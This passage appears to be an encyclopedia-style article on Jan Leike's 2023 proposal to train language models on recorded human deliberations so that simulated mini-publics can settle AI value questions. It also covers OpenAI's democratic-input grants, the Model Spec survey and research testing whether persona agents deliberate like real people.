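# Jan Leike's proposal for importing society's values into AI

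## What did Leike propose, and how would it work?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it starts with the simplest case, getting one system to learn what one person wants and then do it. A chatbot with millions of users raises a further problem, because its developer has to choose how it behaves for all of them and they disagree about what that behaviour should be.

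In March 2023 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, suggested a way to handle such disagreements. A developer would record people deliberating on contested questions and train a language model (the kind of text-producing system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT) to imitate them. When an AI system later encountered a new question of values, copies of the trained model would deliberate on it and produce an answer.

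Leike (2023) published the proposal on his personal newsletter as *A proposal for importing society's values*. He began by saying that he wanted to discuss these ideas and that OpenAI did not necessarily share them or plan to act on them. He added that he was not a social scientist and that several disciplines had important contributions to make. He wanted something that a developer could build in the medium term and that would clearly improve on current practice. A commentator in the forum thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 13, 2023* dates the post to 9 March and gives Leike's own name for the scheme, "simulated deliberative democracy". That May, OpenAI announced grants for experiments with democratic input to AI.

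### One user's preferences and everybody's

Leike distinguishes aligning an AI system with individual preferences from aligning it with group preferences. The first means giving each person a system that speaks their language, works within their worldview and adapts to their tastes. The second means finding out what a whole population wants people to be allowed to use the system for and how it wants the system to behave by default. Some of those decisions have to apply to every user, and some will override what a particular user wants.

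Somebody has to find out what a group's preferences are, and this has little to do with engineering. Technology companies mostly decided by themselves. Leike gave the example of OpenAI, his employer, where staff wrote content policies on what the models may say and do, then trained the models to follow them. The staff often disagreed about the details and about how cautious to be, which he thought natural because these were disagreements about values. He worried more that, without a better process, commercial incentives would settle the matter by default, and the most profitable answer may not be the one that serves people best.

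Leike is concerned with disagreements over value questions, on which reasonable people with the same information may still differ because they care about different things. Examples include whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke and what it should say when someone asks about abortion. He expected much weightier questions as AI systems took part in more decisions, such as which scientific research to pursue or which drugs are safe to approve. Those decisions also require expertise, for example to estimate how often a drug damages the liver, but experts who agree on that figure can still disagree about whether the benefit is worth the risk.

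Leike proposes a process for answering these questions rather than answering them himself. He concedes that a first version would fall short of his own criteria for a good process.

### Why simulate the public?

The process borrows from deliberative democracy, in which people study and discuss a question before they decide. Deliberative democracy usually works through mini-publics, small groups of citizens who deliberate on behalf of a larger public. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes mini-publics as combining sortition, the random selection of citizens who represent the wider population, with deliberation, reasoned debate among them on matters of common concern. Organisers often adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and education. The members learn about the subject, question people who know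 about it, argue with each other and reach a decision.

Convening a mini-public for every value question an AI system faces would be too expensive and too slow. Leike says a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and there are millions of such questions, many of them tiny. At $200,000 each, a million mini-publics would cost $200 billion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes citizens' assemblies as expensive and hard to scale. A mini-public also takes weeks or months, and Leike wanted at least a provisional answer within minutes.

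He illustrates the gap with Constitutional AI, a method from the rival developer Anthropic in which a written list of principles guides a model's training. A democratic process could write the list but could not judge every example that the developer labels using it, and those judgements turn the general principles into particular behaviour. The blogger Scott Alexander (2025) similarly writes in *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* that an AI system might have reason to consult its assembly several times per chat.

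The case for simulation therefore depends heavily on its low price. In a footnote, Leike estimates that gpt-3.5-turbo, a cheap OpenAI model of the time, produced text for about one two-hundredth of what the fastest typist would cost at the US minimum wage. At the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, the model would produce an hour's worth of typing for about 3.6 cents, so one dollar would buy more than 27 hours of deliberation.

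That figure understates the cost, because it counts only the text that the model writes. In a group discussion, each copy also has to process what the others have said before it adds anything, and the developer pays for that computation too. Leike expects the cost to be considerable for questions that a short discussion cannot settle. Even so, if a thorough simulated deliberation cost $100, a million of them would cost $100 million, which is still two thousand times cheaper than holding real ones at $200,000 each.

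### The four steps

Leike's recipe runs as follows:

1. Collect a set of value questions, beginning with ones that chatbots already face.
2. Hire people with varied backgrounds, have them deliberate on those questions with help from AI assistants, and record their discussions and decisions.
3. Fine-tune a language model on the recordings (that is, train an existing model further on this particular material), giving it each participant's background along with what that participant said.
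4. For a new value question, have copies of the model deliberate, each with a different background, and combine the outcome into one answer.

To collect value questions, Leike would pay people to go through chatbot conversations and flag those where the answer might depend on values. He lists statements that could cause controversy, including those on culturally or politically sensitive topics; grey areas in the content policy; and defaults that some users might object to. The collection would exclude most mathematics problems and plain factual questions, because they require thinking and leave little to disagree about once someone has done it. It would also exclude personal customisation. Leike wants everyone to be able to adjust an AI system to their own values as easily as possible, within limits, and the value questions concern those limits and the defaults.

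The people a developer can hire for the recording will never match the people the technology affects, so Leike proposes documenting who the participants are. The simulation can correct for the mismatch later. Each participant writes one or two pages about what has shaped their opinions, including their upbringing, politics, firm moral convictions and formative experiences. Leike prefers this to a list of demographic traits because people of the same age, sex and income often hold very different views. The self-description should make it as easy as possible to get the model to express that person's opinion on a given topic.

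Participants then inform themselves and talk to each other. In the simplest version, each would work alone and write down an opinion, and the organisers would collect the results. But Leike expects discussion to matter because it lets people probe each other's views and find out which compromises are possible. His guiding principle is that AI should do as much of the cognitive labour as possible while people supply the values. On the abortion question, an AI assistant might prepare a neutral briefing, like a Wikipedia article, covering the main arguments and scientific uncertainties. Participants would read it, question the assistant, debate with each other and finally explain how they would decide. Another AI system could facilitate the discussion, helping participants understand each other without judging anyone or taking a side.

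This part of the design depends heavily on the assistants, and a slanted briefing would slant every deliberation based on it. Leike admits that the assistants of early 2023 were not truthful enough for the job, though he was optimistic that they soon would be. He also admits that Wikipedia is an imperfect model of neutrality, since it over-represents the views of its moderators.

The training in step 3 is imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded human behaviour, here people's contributions to a discussion. In the most direct version, the model receives a participant's self-description and the discussion so far, and training adjusts it to make that participant's actual next contribution more probable. The self-description later allows one model to imitate many people, a technique called background conditioning. Given the pages a retired nurse wrote about herself,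 for example, the model should argue roughly as she would. Leike contrasts the approach with the moral parliament, a thought experiment in which delegates for rival moral theories negotiate a decision. His delegates would represent actual people, with whatever mixture of principle, habit and experience those people bring to a question.

In the last step, the copies form a simulated mini-public and deliberate as the recorded people did, with the same assistants and tools. The developer chooses its members by choosing backgrounds, and doesn't have to find people who are available at the same time. Leike would still check a share of the results against real people, to catch cases where the model goes badly wrong on unfamiliar questions. These checks work only if the backgrounds belong to real people who could hold the same deliberation. Elsewhere in the post, he counts it as an advantage that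 the process could simulate members of groups so specific that they have no members at all, but nobody could check those simulations against real people.

Leike also considers that a simulated person may know too little about a subject to know what to ask, and that the first explanation they receive could push them towards one conclusion. Making the simulated people smarter would help, but real people's values tend to change as they learn more and think more critically, so a smarter copy may no longer represent the original. His long-term suggestion is to replace each human deliberator with an AI system much smarter than that person and closely aligned with them. This would reduce the problem of group preferences to aligning one AI system with one human, which most alignment research already addresses, but any problems unsolved there would remain.

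### Measuring the imitation

Leike says the training is fairly simple if the developer has been careful with the data. It is harder to tell whether the training worked, and he considers three ways to measure this.

Validation loss, the standard measure, tests how much probability the trained model gives to the words in recordings the developer held back from training. But the score depends on exact wording. "I could live with that" and "that would be acceptable to me" express the same position, yet a model that predicts one phrase scores poorly when the participant used the other. Leike finds this measure uninformative because he cares about the spirit of a person's values and reasoning.

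Ratings from the participants would be a closer measure. Each participant in the recordings would score how well the model expresses their values and their way of deliberating, and would compare different versions of it. The ratings would show whether these people feel well represented, but they wouldn't cover anyone else, and someone may approve of their imitation in conversation without knowing how it would behave in a group.

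Leike prefers to test the simulation by giving it and a real mini-public the same question and checking whether they reach the same decision. He prefers this measure because it comes closest to the simulation's purpose, which is to reach the decision a real mini-public would have reached. It is also the most expensive measure, since every data point requires a real mini-public. At the prices he gives, a test on 50 questions would cost many millions of dollars. He does not discuss the possibility that two real mini-publics might disagree about the same question. A developer would have to know how often that happens before blaming the model for a mismatch.

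### From many opinions to one answer

Participants may still disagree after deliberating, so the process needs a rule for aggregating their views into a decision. In Scott Alexander's summary of the proposal, the human participants finish with a vote. Leike's own version is less specific. He lets the participants reach a compromise or a decision, and for the simulation he discusses three options without choosing between them.

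One option is to let the copies debate until they compromise. Leike is not sure that every value question has a workable compromise, but he thinks AI assistance would make finding one much more likely, for instance by proposing options that people had overlooked or dismissed too quickly. A developer could also make the simulated participants more willing to compromise than their human counterparts, though he points out that this would make them less faithful copies.

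Another is an ordinary vote, possibly one in which voters rank the options. The voters would be simulated people of varied backgrounds who have read all the discussions. Leike cautions that such votes tend to go against minorities with strong feelings.

Quadratic voting is meant to help with that. Each voter has a budget of credits and may buy several votes on one question, but *n* votes cost *n*² credits. The first vote costs one credit, the second three more, and the third five more. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, people who care more about a question will buy more votes on it.

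An example, which is not Leike's, shows the difference. Of ten participants choosing between A and B, seven mildly favour A and three strongly favour B.

| Rule | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7 × 1 = 7 | 3 × 1 = 3 | A wins |
| Quadratic voting | 7 × 1 = 7 (1 credit each) | 3 × 3 = 9 (9 credits each) | B wins |

The same ten people with the same opinions choose A under one rule and B under the other. But the minority would lose 6 to 7 if its members cared only enough to cast two votes each, using four credits apiece.

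A well-known weakness of quadratic voting in real elections is that voters can avoid the rising price of extra votes by paying other people to vote their way. In the example, a supporter of B who wants a fourth vote has to pay seven more credits for it, while a bystander with no opinion could cast a first vote for B for one credit. If the supporter pays the bystander three credits to do so, both gain. With enough deals like this, the rising price no longer restrains anyone. Leike notes that such a black market is very hard to suppress among people, whereas a developer who simulates the voters can prevent them from trading.

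Even in simulation, credits measure how much people care only if those people have something else to spend them on. If each simulated mini-public dissolved after a single question, every participant would have reason to spend their entire budget on that question, and with equal budgets the seven would win again. The copies would need budgets that carry over from one question to the next, and Leike does not say how that would work. He does propose testing how fragile a result is by rerunning the deliberation with different participants or a different rule, which is easy with copies of a model and close to impossible with people.

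### A button for contesting an answer

As an example, Leike imagines a button beside every ChatGPT response that lets the user object to it. Pressing the button convenes a simulated mini-public to decide whether the response was appropriate in that conversation. The user can read the full deliberation and its outcome on another page, and can join in. If the mini-public disagrees with what ChatGPT said, the user can send the case to human reviewers, and it can be used to train the model further. A user who prefers privacy can have the discussion discarded.

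The button would let every user inspect and challenge the value judgements in an AI system's answers. Ordinary complaint channels do this too, but they favour people who complain often and loudly. With the button, an objection would only start the process, and the balance of opinion in the simulated group would decide the outcome. A thousand complaints from one faction should therefore count for no more than one.

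Leike insists that people must still take part in important decisions, through real mini-publics or other democratic institutions. He presents the simulation as a much cheaper approximation to those institutions, for the many detailed questions they could never reach. He gives no rule for telling which decisions are important enough to need people, and the boundary is hard to draw from his own examples. The racist joke clearly belongs with the simulation. Drug approval, which he also lists among the questions AI systems will face, looks like a decision for people, but it would also break down into thousands of smaller judgements about acceptable risk, each too minor to justify its own mini-public.

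## How is the proposal connected to OpenAI's work on democratic input?

Eleven weeks after Leike's post, OpenAI offered to fund experiments in which real people would decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), dated 25 May, announced ten grants of $100,000 each from the company's nonprofit arm. Each winning team would design a democratic process, build a prototype, test it with at least 500 participants and publish a report by 20 October. OpenAI did not promise to follow the results. It called the grants a first step towards a more global process and said such efforts should complement government regulation of AI rather than replace it.

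Teams chose their questions from a list or wrote their own. The list included how far a chatbot should adapt to a user's tastes, when it may give medical or legal advice, and how it should handle women's rights in places where local law or culture differs. These are value questions in Leike's sense, since they concern an AI system's defaults and limits. OpenAI kept to questions about model behaviour because it could change a model to fit a recommended policy and compare it with the unchanged version. It cared more about finding better ways to answer these questions than about the answers themselves.

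OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which "a broadly representative group of people" exchange opinions, deliberate, and then reach a decision in a transparent way. Leike's simulated mini-public might meet the transparency requirement, because anyone could read the discussion and see how the developer combined the views. But it would not count as a representative group of people, because its members are copies of a model. Only the step of his proposal in which people deliberate for the recordings could qualify.

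### Shared people, uncertain influence

Leike ends his post by thanking eleven people, six of whom also appear in OpenAI's announcement. Tyna Eloundou and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, are two of the announcement's seven authors. Miles Brundage, Ryan Lowe, Aviv Ovadya and Michiel Bakker are in its acknowledgements. Ovadya later advised the grant teams. Leike is neither an author of the announcement nor in its acknowledgements.

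At least two of the people who designed the programme had therefore discussed Leike's ideas with him before they announced it. They may or may not have used those ideas, and some of the influence ran the other way. Leike credits Lowe with suggesting that a developer could use clustering, a technique for sorting similar items into groups, to put together a simulated mini-public. He also thanks the writer Brian Christian for teaching him about deliberative democracy. Leike and the programme drew on some of the same outside work. He links to the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that OpenAI named as a partner in May.

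Billy Perrigo, who reported on the programme for TIME, gives more of the credit to other people. Perrigo (2024), in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, describes a meeting in early May 2023 between Colin Megill, Zaremba and six other OpenAI staff. Zaremba wanted help from Megill, who had co-founded Polis, an online tool on which participants vote on each other's short statements and software identifies the ones that otherwise opposed groups support. In Perrigo's account, computer scientists at OpenAI were working on how to align AI with human values, while strategy and policy staff worried about whose values those should be. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Perrigo that November that AI could "just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences". Altman's plan was to ask people what they want on a huge scale, whereas Leike wanted to predict what they would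 decide.

Leike treated the problem as work for others. In *24*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Filan (2023) asked him which research outside his team would help it most. Leike had just become co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to align AI systems much smarter than people. He first named a fair and legitimate process for eliciting values from society, where he saw many open problems. He said his team would work out how to align one system with one set of human values, and that it was a separate question what those values should be and how to "import them from society". He also complained that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings favours the most common view among the raters, so the outcome depends heavily on who the raters are. He did not suggest simulated deliberation as the solution.

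At most, this evidence supports the view that Leike's proposal was part of a conversation inside OpenAI that also led to the grants. Neither OpenAI in its announcement nor Leike in his remarks to Filan credited the proposal with starting the programme.

### General rules and individual cases

The grants mostly funded projects in which real people deliberated about general rules, whereas Leike wanted simulated people to judge individual cases. The two approaches could be combined, with the public writing the rules and the simulation applying them.

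The grants might have produced Leike's training data if OpenAI had asked the teams for recordings of the discussions and the participants' life stories. It asked instead for public reports and open-source code, which aren't enough to train a model to argue as a particular person would. Ten projects with 500 participants each come to at least 5,000 people, far more than a developer would need for a first attempt.

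One project did start from individual cases. In OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a recorded talk, Kevin Feng of the University of Washington explained why his team thought general rules were not enough. For example, a policy might tell a chatbot to consider both sides of political controversies, and a user might then ask how the Green Party's position on carbon emissions compares with those of three other Canadian parties. The policy gives no guidance on how to treat four sides.

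Feng's team collected 33 legal questions, some from an online advice forum and some written by a lawyer, and showed 20 legal experts possible AI responses. The experts identified what made a response appropriate, and the team used those considerations to produce variations on the original questions. In the Green Party example, the user might want a neutral overview, or might be a campaign manager who wants to promote the party. The resulting collection could help people write better rules, or a chatbot could look up the most similar case before it answers. Like Leike's proposal, this extends a few human judgements to many new cases, but the developer has to decide which old case a new one resembles instead of trusting a model's imitation of people.

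The funded project closest to simulation was Generative Social Choice, from a team that included the Harvard computer scientist Ariel Procaccia. OpenAI's report on the grants, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), describes it as a method for picking out a few key positions that show the range of opinion in a group. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, usually assumes a short list of options that everyone can rate. In this project, the options are all the statements that somebody could write, and no participant could rate more than a handful. The team used a language model to draft statements that a given set of participants might support, and to predict from what a participant has already said how that person would rate a statement they have not seen.

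Suppose the team wants five statements to represent 100 people, so that each statement represents 20. The procedure runs like this:

1. The model drafts candidate statements and predicts how each of the 100 people would rate them.
2. For each candidate, the procedure looks at the 20 people who would like it most and notes the lowest rating among them. It picks the candidate for which that rating is highest.
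3. Those 20 people now have their statement. The procedure sets them aside and starts again with the other 80, until everyone has one.

A view that 20 people share and 80 reject can win a place this way, though it would lose any majority vote. If the model's drafts and predictions were perfect, there would also be a mathematical guarantee that no group of 20 could find another statement they would all rate at least "good", for example, while all rating their own statement below "good". Real models make mistakes, so how well the guarantee holds depends on how accurate the predictions are.

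This use of a model is much more modest than Leike's. The model predicts only the ratings that people who have already taken part would give, and the team can check a prediction by asking them. The copies of people in Leike's proposal would have to argue, respond to others and change their minds, on questions that the people themselves may never have considered.

### What the ten teams found

Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for the ten grants. OpenAI reported the results in January 2024, and the most troublesome finding for Leike's proposal was that people's views often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that a process should go deep enough to reach more stable values and run often enough to detect real changes. Leike had planned for slow change. He thought a developer could fairly easily record new deliberations and retrain the model as society's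 morals developed. Day-to-day change is harder to handle because a recording captures each participant's views on a particular day. A simulation is easy to rerun, but it will keep reproducing those views until someone makes new recordings.

Most teams also struggled to recruit people with little access to the internet. This skewed the results, since some teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, also found that speech recognition software struggled to transcribe discussions in Tagalog and other local languages. Leike hoped to correct for an unrepresentative set of participants by choosing different backgrounds for the simulated participants. That works only if the model can already predict well how the missing people would argue, and people who are rarely online have written little of the text it could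 learn this from.

The most encouraging result came from a team called Collective Dialogues, which looked for policies that opposing groups would both support. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. These figures show that such guidelines exist, but not that Americans mostly agree about vaccines, because the process searched for wording that each side could accept. Leike's mini-publics would often face a different kind of question, where everyone accepts the general rule but people disagree about how it applies to a particular answer to a particular user.

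But each of this team's sessions included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and majority voting gave them results they strongly disliked. Leike considered quadratic voting because ordinary votes have this weakness. Another team, Inclusive.AI, let participants spread voting tokens over many statements to show how strongly they felt. It found that people saw a voting method as fairer and more democratic when it registered strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say.

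Some participants were nervous about AI helping to write policy at all. Collective Dialogues found that the public still saw its process as trustworthy when people handled some steps, such as editing AI-drafted clauses (done by experts) or holding a final vote (done by participants). Leike's simulation could reach a decision with no people involved.

### From the grants to the Model Spec

With the January report, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models. At OpenAI's event that April, team member Teddy Lee said that aligning a superintelligence with one person would be an incredible achievement, but that somebody also has to elicit and combine the views of many people. He called this complementary to the work of Leike's Superalignment team. Leike had divided the problem in the same way a year earlier. He left OpenAI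 a month after Lee's talk and soon joined Anthropic. Eloundou stayed and became the clearest personal link between Leike's post and OpenAI's later work on public input.

The team's largest published exercise was a survey about the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which Eloundou co-wrote, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to twenty requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking. They did this alone, so the exercise measured considered opinions without group deliberation.

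To compare those opinions with the Model Spec, the researchers had a language model rank the same responses according to the document. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledged that the 80% figure is hard to interpret. The Model Spec can be read in more than one way, and the model that applied it had learned from human preferences in its earlier training, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'.

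The researchers then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A model drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants, and a researcher separately read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The manual method was slower but caught things the model missed, including participants' concern about an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation. The researchers did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

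OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news summary, the adopted changes included new guidelines on political content. OpenAI's reviewers also considered dangers that a participant looking at a single answer could not see, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. That is a sensible reason to overrule a survey, but it is also a reason to have people deliberate, because participants who had heard about the danger could have weighed it themselves.

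In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released more of what the participants had said in *CoVal*, a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 requests. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. They often disagreed. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another was that it should include the Islamic context.

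These criteria can be used to score new answers. In the fuller version of the dataset, each criterion that an answer meets adds to its score the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average and a single rater. Participants could not see the criteria that others had added, so each of those was rated only by its author. As a result, criteria from the public counted for less than criteria from the researchers with the same average rating.

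Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of them new to the study. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores were better at predicting the group's combined ranking, putting about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order. This is the closest OpenAI's published work on collective alignment comes to Leike's aim of using recorded human judgements to predict new ones. But the test used new answers to old questions, while Leike's simulation would have to answer questions that no participant had seen.

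CoVal also uses a small amount of simulation. To write the answers that participants ranked in the original survey, a model first came up with different views of the ideal answer, then answered as someone holding each view might. The model supplied the simulated viewpoints and real people judged the resulting answers, which reverses the roles in Leike's plan.

OpenAI has continued to present public input as part of its plans. In March 2026, it said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that it was investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment. A later post on its alignment blog, about training models to have beneficial traits, leaves the choice of values to "societal deliberation and collective input". None of the company's published work on collective alignment involves deliberation by simulated people. Leike does not appear to have returned to the proposal since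 he moved to Anthropic.

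## Can language models stand in for a deliberating public?

Researchers outside OpenAI have tested whether language models can simulate people who deliberate. For Leike's proposal to work, the simulated participants must start with the same range of opinions as the population they represent, and discussion must change their minds in roughly the way it changes people's. A simulated mini-public that starts with the wrong opinions represents a different population, and the developer gains nothing from running the discussion if participants' changes of mind are unrelated to what the others said.

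Leike warned that language models absorb harmful stereotypes from their training text, and that fine-tuning would reduce these but not easily remove them. He thought models might always do worse on very unusual views. He also thought that, in 2023, it was technically hard to make a simulated participant learn about a new subject and change its mind during a discussion. He expected larger models and more data to reduce these errors, and his planned checks against real people to catch the rest.

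### The opinions that agents start with

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions in South Korea. The study used persona agents, which are copies of a language model that are each given a profile of a person and answer as that person would. The 640 profiles described fictional Koreans, with equal numbers for each combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each agent chose between two positions on eight policy questions, four about the environment and four about the low birth rate. The researchers compared the answers with two national surveys of roughly 3,000 people each.

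Across demographic groups, the share of agents choosing a position differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points. These figures are for GPT-6-sol, the OpenAI model used for the main results. The agents agreed with each other far more than the public did. For example, virtually all of them preferred promoting flexible work for parents to raising the cap on parental-leave pay, compared with only 61% of survey respondents.

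The agents did no better than chance at predicting the direction of differences between groups, so a developer could not fix their answers just by correcting for a constant lean. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference ten times. The other five models in the study did no better, and their overall errors ranged from 23 to 31 points.

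The agents also showed much less disagreement within demographic groups than real people did. For three of the environmental questions, the researchers went back to the original survey, which let people pick a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time. Two agents matched on the same traits did so 46% to 47% of the time. A simulation that relies on demographic traits, which Leike wanted to avoid, would erase this disagreement.

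Longer profiles did not solve the problem. The model's answers were on average 41 points from the survey results with no profile, 30 points with the four demographic traits, and 31 points with a written narrative about the person added. This is weak evidence against Leike's long self-descriptions because the narratives were about invented people.

### Whether agents persuade each other

Jang and colleagues then put the agents in groups of six, three on each side of a question, and gave each agent three turns to speak. Every agent answered the survey privately before the discussion and after each round. On the surface, the deliberation looked successful, because between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, they responded to each other's points, and they gave more reasons as the discussion went on.

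To find out whether the discussion had caused the changes, the researchers ran the same agents again in a monologue. Each agent spoke three times about the same question but saw only its own earlier statements. The monologue was a control, like the untreated group in a drug trial. If agents change sides just as often when they are alone, their changes of mind during the discussion are no evidence that they persuaded each other.

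In five of the six models, the monologues and debates produced nearly the same results. Averaged over the questions, the number of agents on a given side differed by less than half an agent out of six. On whether to protect the environment at some cost to economic growth, evenly divided groups of GPT-6-sol agents ended with an average of 5.7 out of six in favour, both with and without discussion. On most questions, even groups that began unanimously on opposite sides ended with similar splits. They usually ended on the side that most agents had chosen in the survey, which suggests that the model's own leaning mattered more than who was in the group.

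Discussion had some effect, mainly on whether to tackle environmental problems through tougher enforcement or voluntary efforts, the one question on which the GPT-6-sol agents had been closely divided beforehand. That is a point in favour of simulation, since divided opinion is the reason to convene a mini-public.

But when one line in the first-round instructions stated which side the agent supported, at most 1% of GPT-6-sol agents changed sides, compared with about half without that line. A developer could therefore produce agents that often change sides or agents that rarely do, and the other participants' arguments would not be the main reason in either case.

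Reading the discussions would not reveal the problem. Two other AI models rated the transcripts on qualities such as respect, the reasons speakers gave, and whether they responded to each other. Rooms in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as rooms in which almost half the participants did, on every measure except appeals to the common good. Leike saw it as an advantage that anyone could read a simulated deliberation and check whether it represented their views properly. But a reader could check only which arguments came up, not whether they affected the outcome.

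### A comparison with a real panel

In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues compared a simulated deliberation with this real mini-public, which is close to the test Leike prefers. They built 498 agents from the records of respondents to the poll's first survey, giving each agent a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

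| | At the start | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

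All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel stayed at about 59% for resuming. A developer who relied on any of them would have got the decision wrong. All the models could name the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked directly, but their simulated votes still did not match it.

The researchers also gave each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label giving the argument's source. When the label named the agent itself, 93% of GPT-6-sol agents switched sides. With no label, 75% did. The share fell to 34% when the label named an expert and 18% when it named a fellow participant. Deliberation depends on people learning from each other, but these agents gave the least weight to arguments labeled as coming from their peers.

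The models did better at telling groups apart here than in the national surveys. In the 21 comparisons where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models identified the more supportive group 17 to 21 times. This may be because these profiles included party affiliation, which the earlier ones lacked. The models' estimates of what share of each group wanted to resume were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

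The simulation also involved much less information and discussion than the real event. The panel's final session lasted three days and included expert presentations and questions to the experts, while the agents had two paragraphs of arguments and three turns each. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A simulation with the briefings and assistants that Leike describes might do better, though it would cost more.

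### Reasons and conclusions

A simulated group could reach the wrong majority and still reason well. Flechtner (2026) tested this in *The Deliberative Deficit* with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "healthcare must remain affordable", and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants, the researcher calculates the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between these two correlations.

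Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.6. If their rankings correlate at 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and the pair scores 0.8. If their rankings correlate at −0.2, the gap is 0.8 and the pair scores −0.6, because they largely agree about the considerations but draw different conclusions. Two people who disagree about both the considerations and the conclusions can still score well. The index therefore rewards a group for understanding why its members disagree rather than for reaching a consensus.

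Flechtner reports 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. For comparison, the agents in a third of the runs answered the survey twice without deliberating. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones. But even when the prompt explained how to deliberate well, the index rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Value questions are more like the healthcare and begging topics than the bridge question.

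The agents also had less disagreement to discuss. The average distance between two members' survey answers was about a third of that in human groups. People moved closer together as they deliberated, while the agents moved slightly further apart.

Flechtner then tried to add the missing variety by sorting real participants' answers into five clusters per topic and writing a profile of each cluster's values for an agent to adopt. These agents began further apart than real people do, but the index still did not rise. In the human assemblies on the same topics, agreement grew more on policies than on considerations. The agents' agreement grew on considerations but not on policies, as if they were adjusting their reasons to fit conclusions they already held.

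That trial was small, with 60 deliberations on three topics. Each profile also concentrated on the views that set its cluster apart, so the agents may have been more extreme than the people they represented. The final survey showed each agent its earlier answers, which could have made it less likely to change them, given how strongly a reminder of their position kept the Korean agents from changing theirs. Still, the trial suggests that a developer cannot get human-like deliberation just by choosing sufficiently different backgrounds for the agents.

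### Helping people deliberate

All these agents were ordinary commercial models following a prompt, whereas Leike wanted to train a model on recorded deliberations. He described a 2022 paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, published before his post, as a first step towards his proposal. The researchers collected preferences from people in different demographic groups, trained a language model on those preferences, and combined the results using several social welfare functions, formulas that turn how well an outcome suits each person into one overall score.

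DeepMind's next system, the Habermas Machine of Tessler and colleagues, helps real people find common ground. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Three to five people each write an opinion on a political question, such as whether Britain should adopt a universal basic income. A model trained to win the group's approval drafts a joint statement, each person criticises it, and the model revises it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators.

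People supplied every opinion and objection in this process, so its success is evidence that AI can assist a deliberation, as Leike also wanted, but not that AI can replace the participants. The participants never see each other's opinions or criticisms. Flechtner questions how much deliberation the process involves, since participants may endorse a statement because its wording suits everyone rather than because they have worked through their differences.

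### Training on what people said

Jarrett and colleagues, who cite Leike's post, used the records of this process to replace part of what people did. They fine-tuned models to write the criticism that a particular participant would make of the group's draft, given that person's opinion on the question and their opinions and criticisms on other questions. The researchers kept 462 of the 2,290 people in the records out of the training to test the models.

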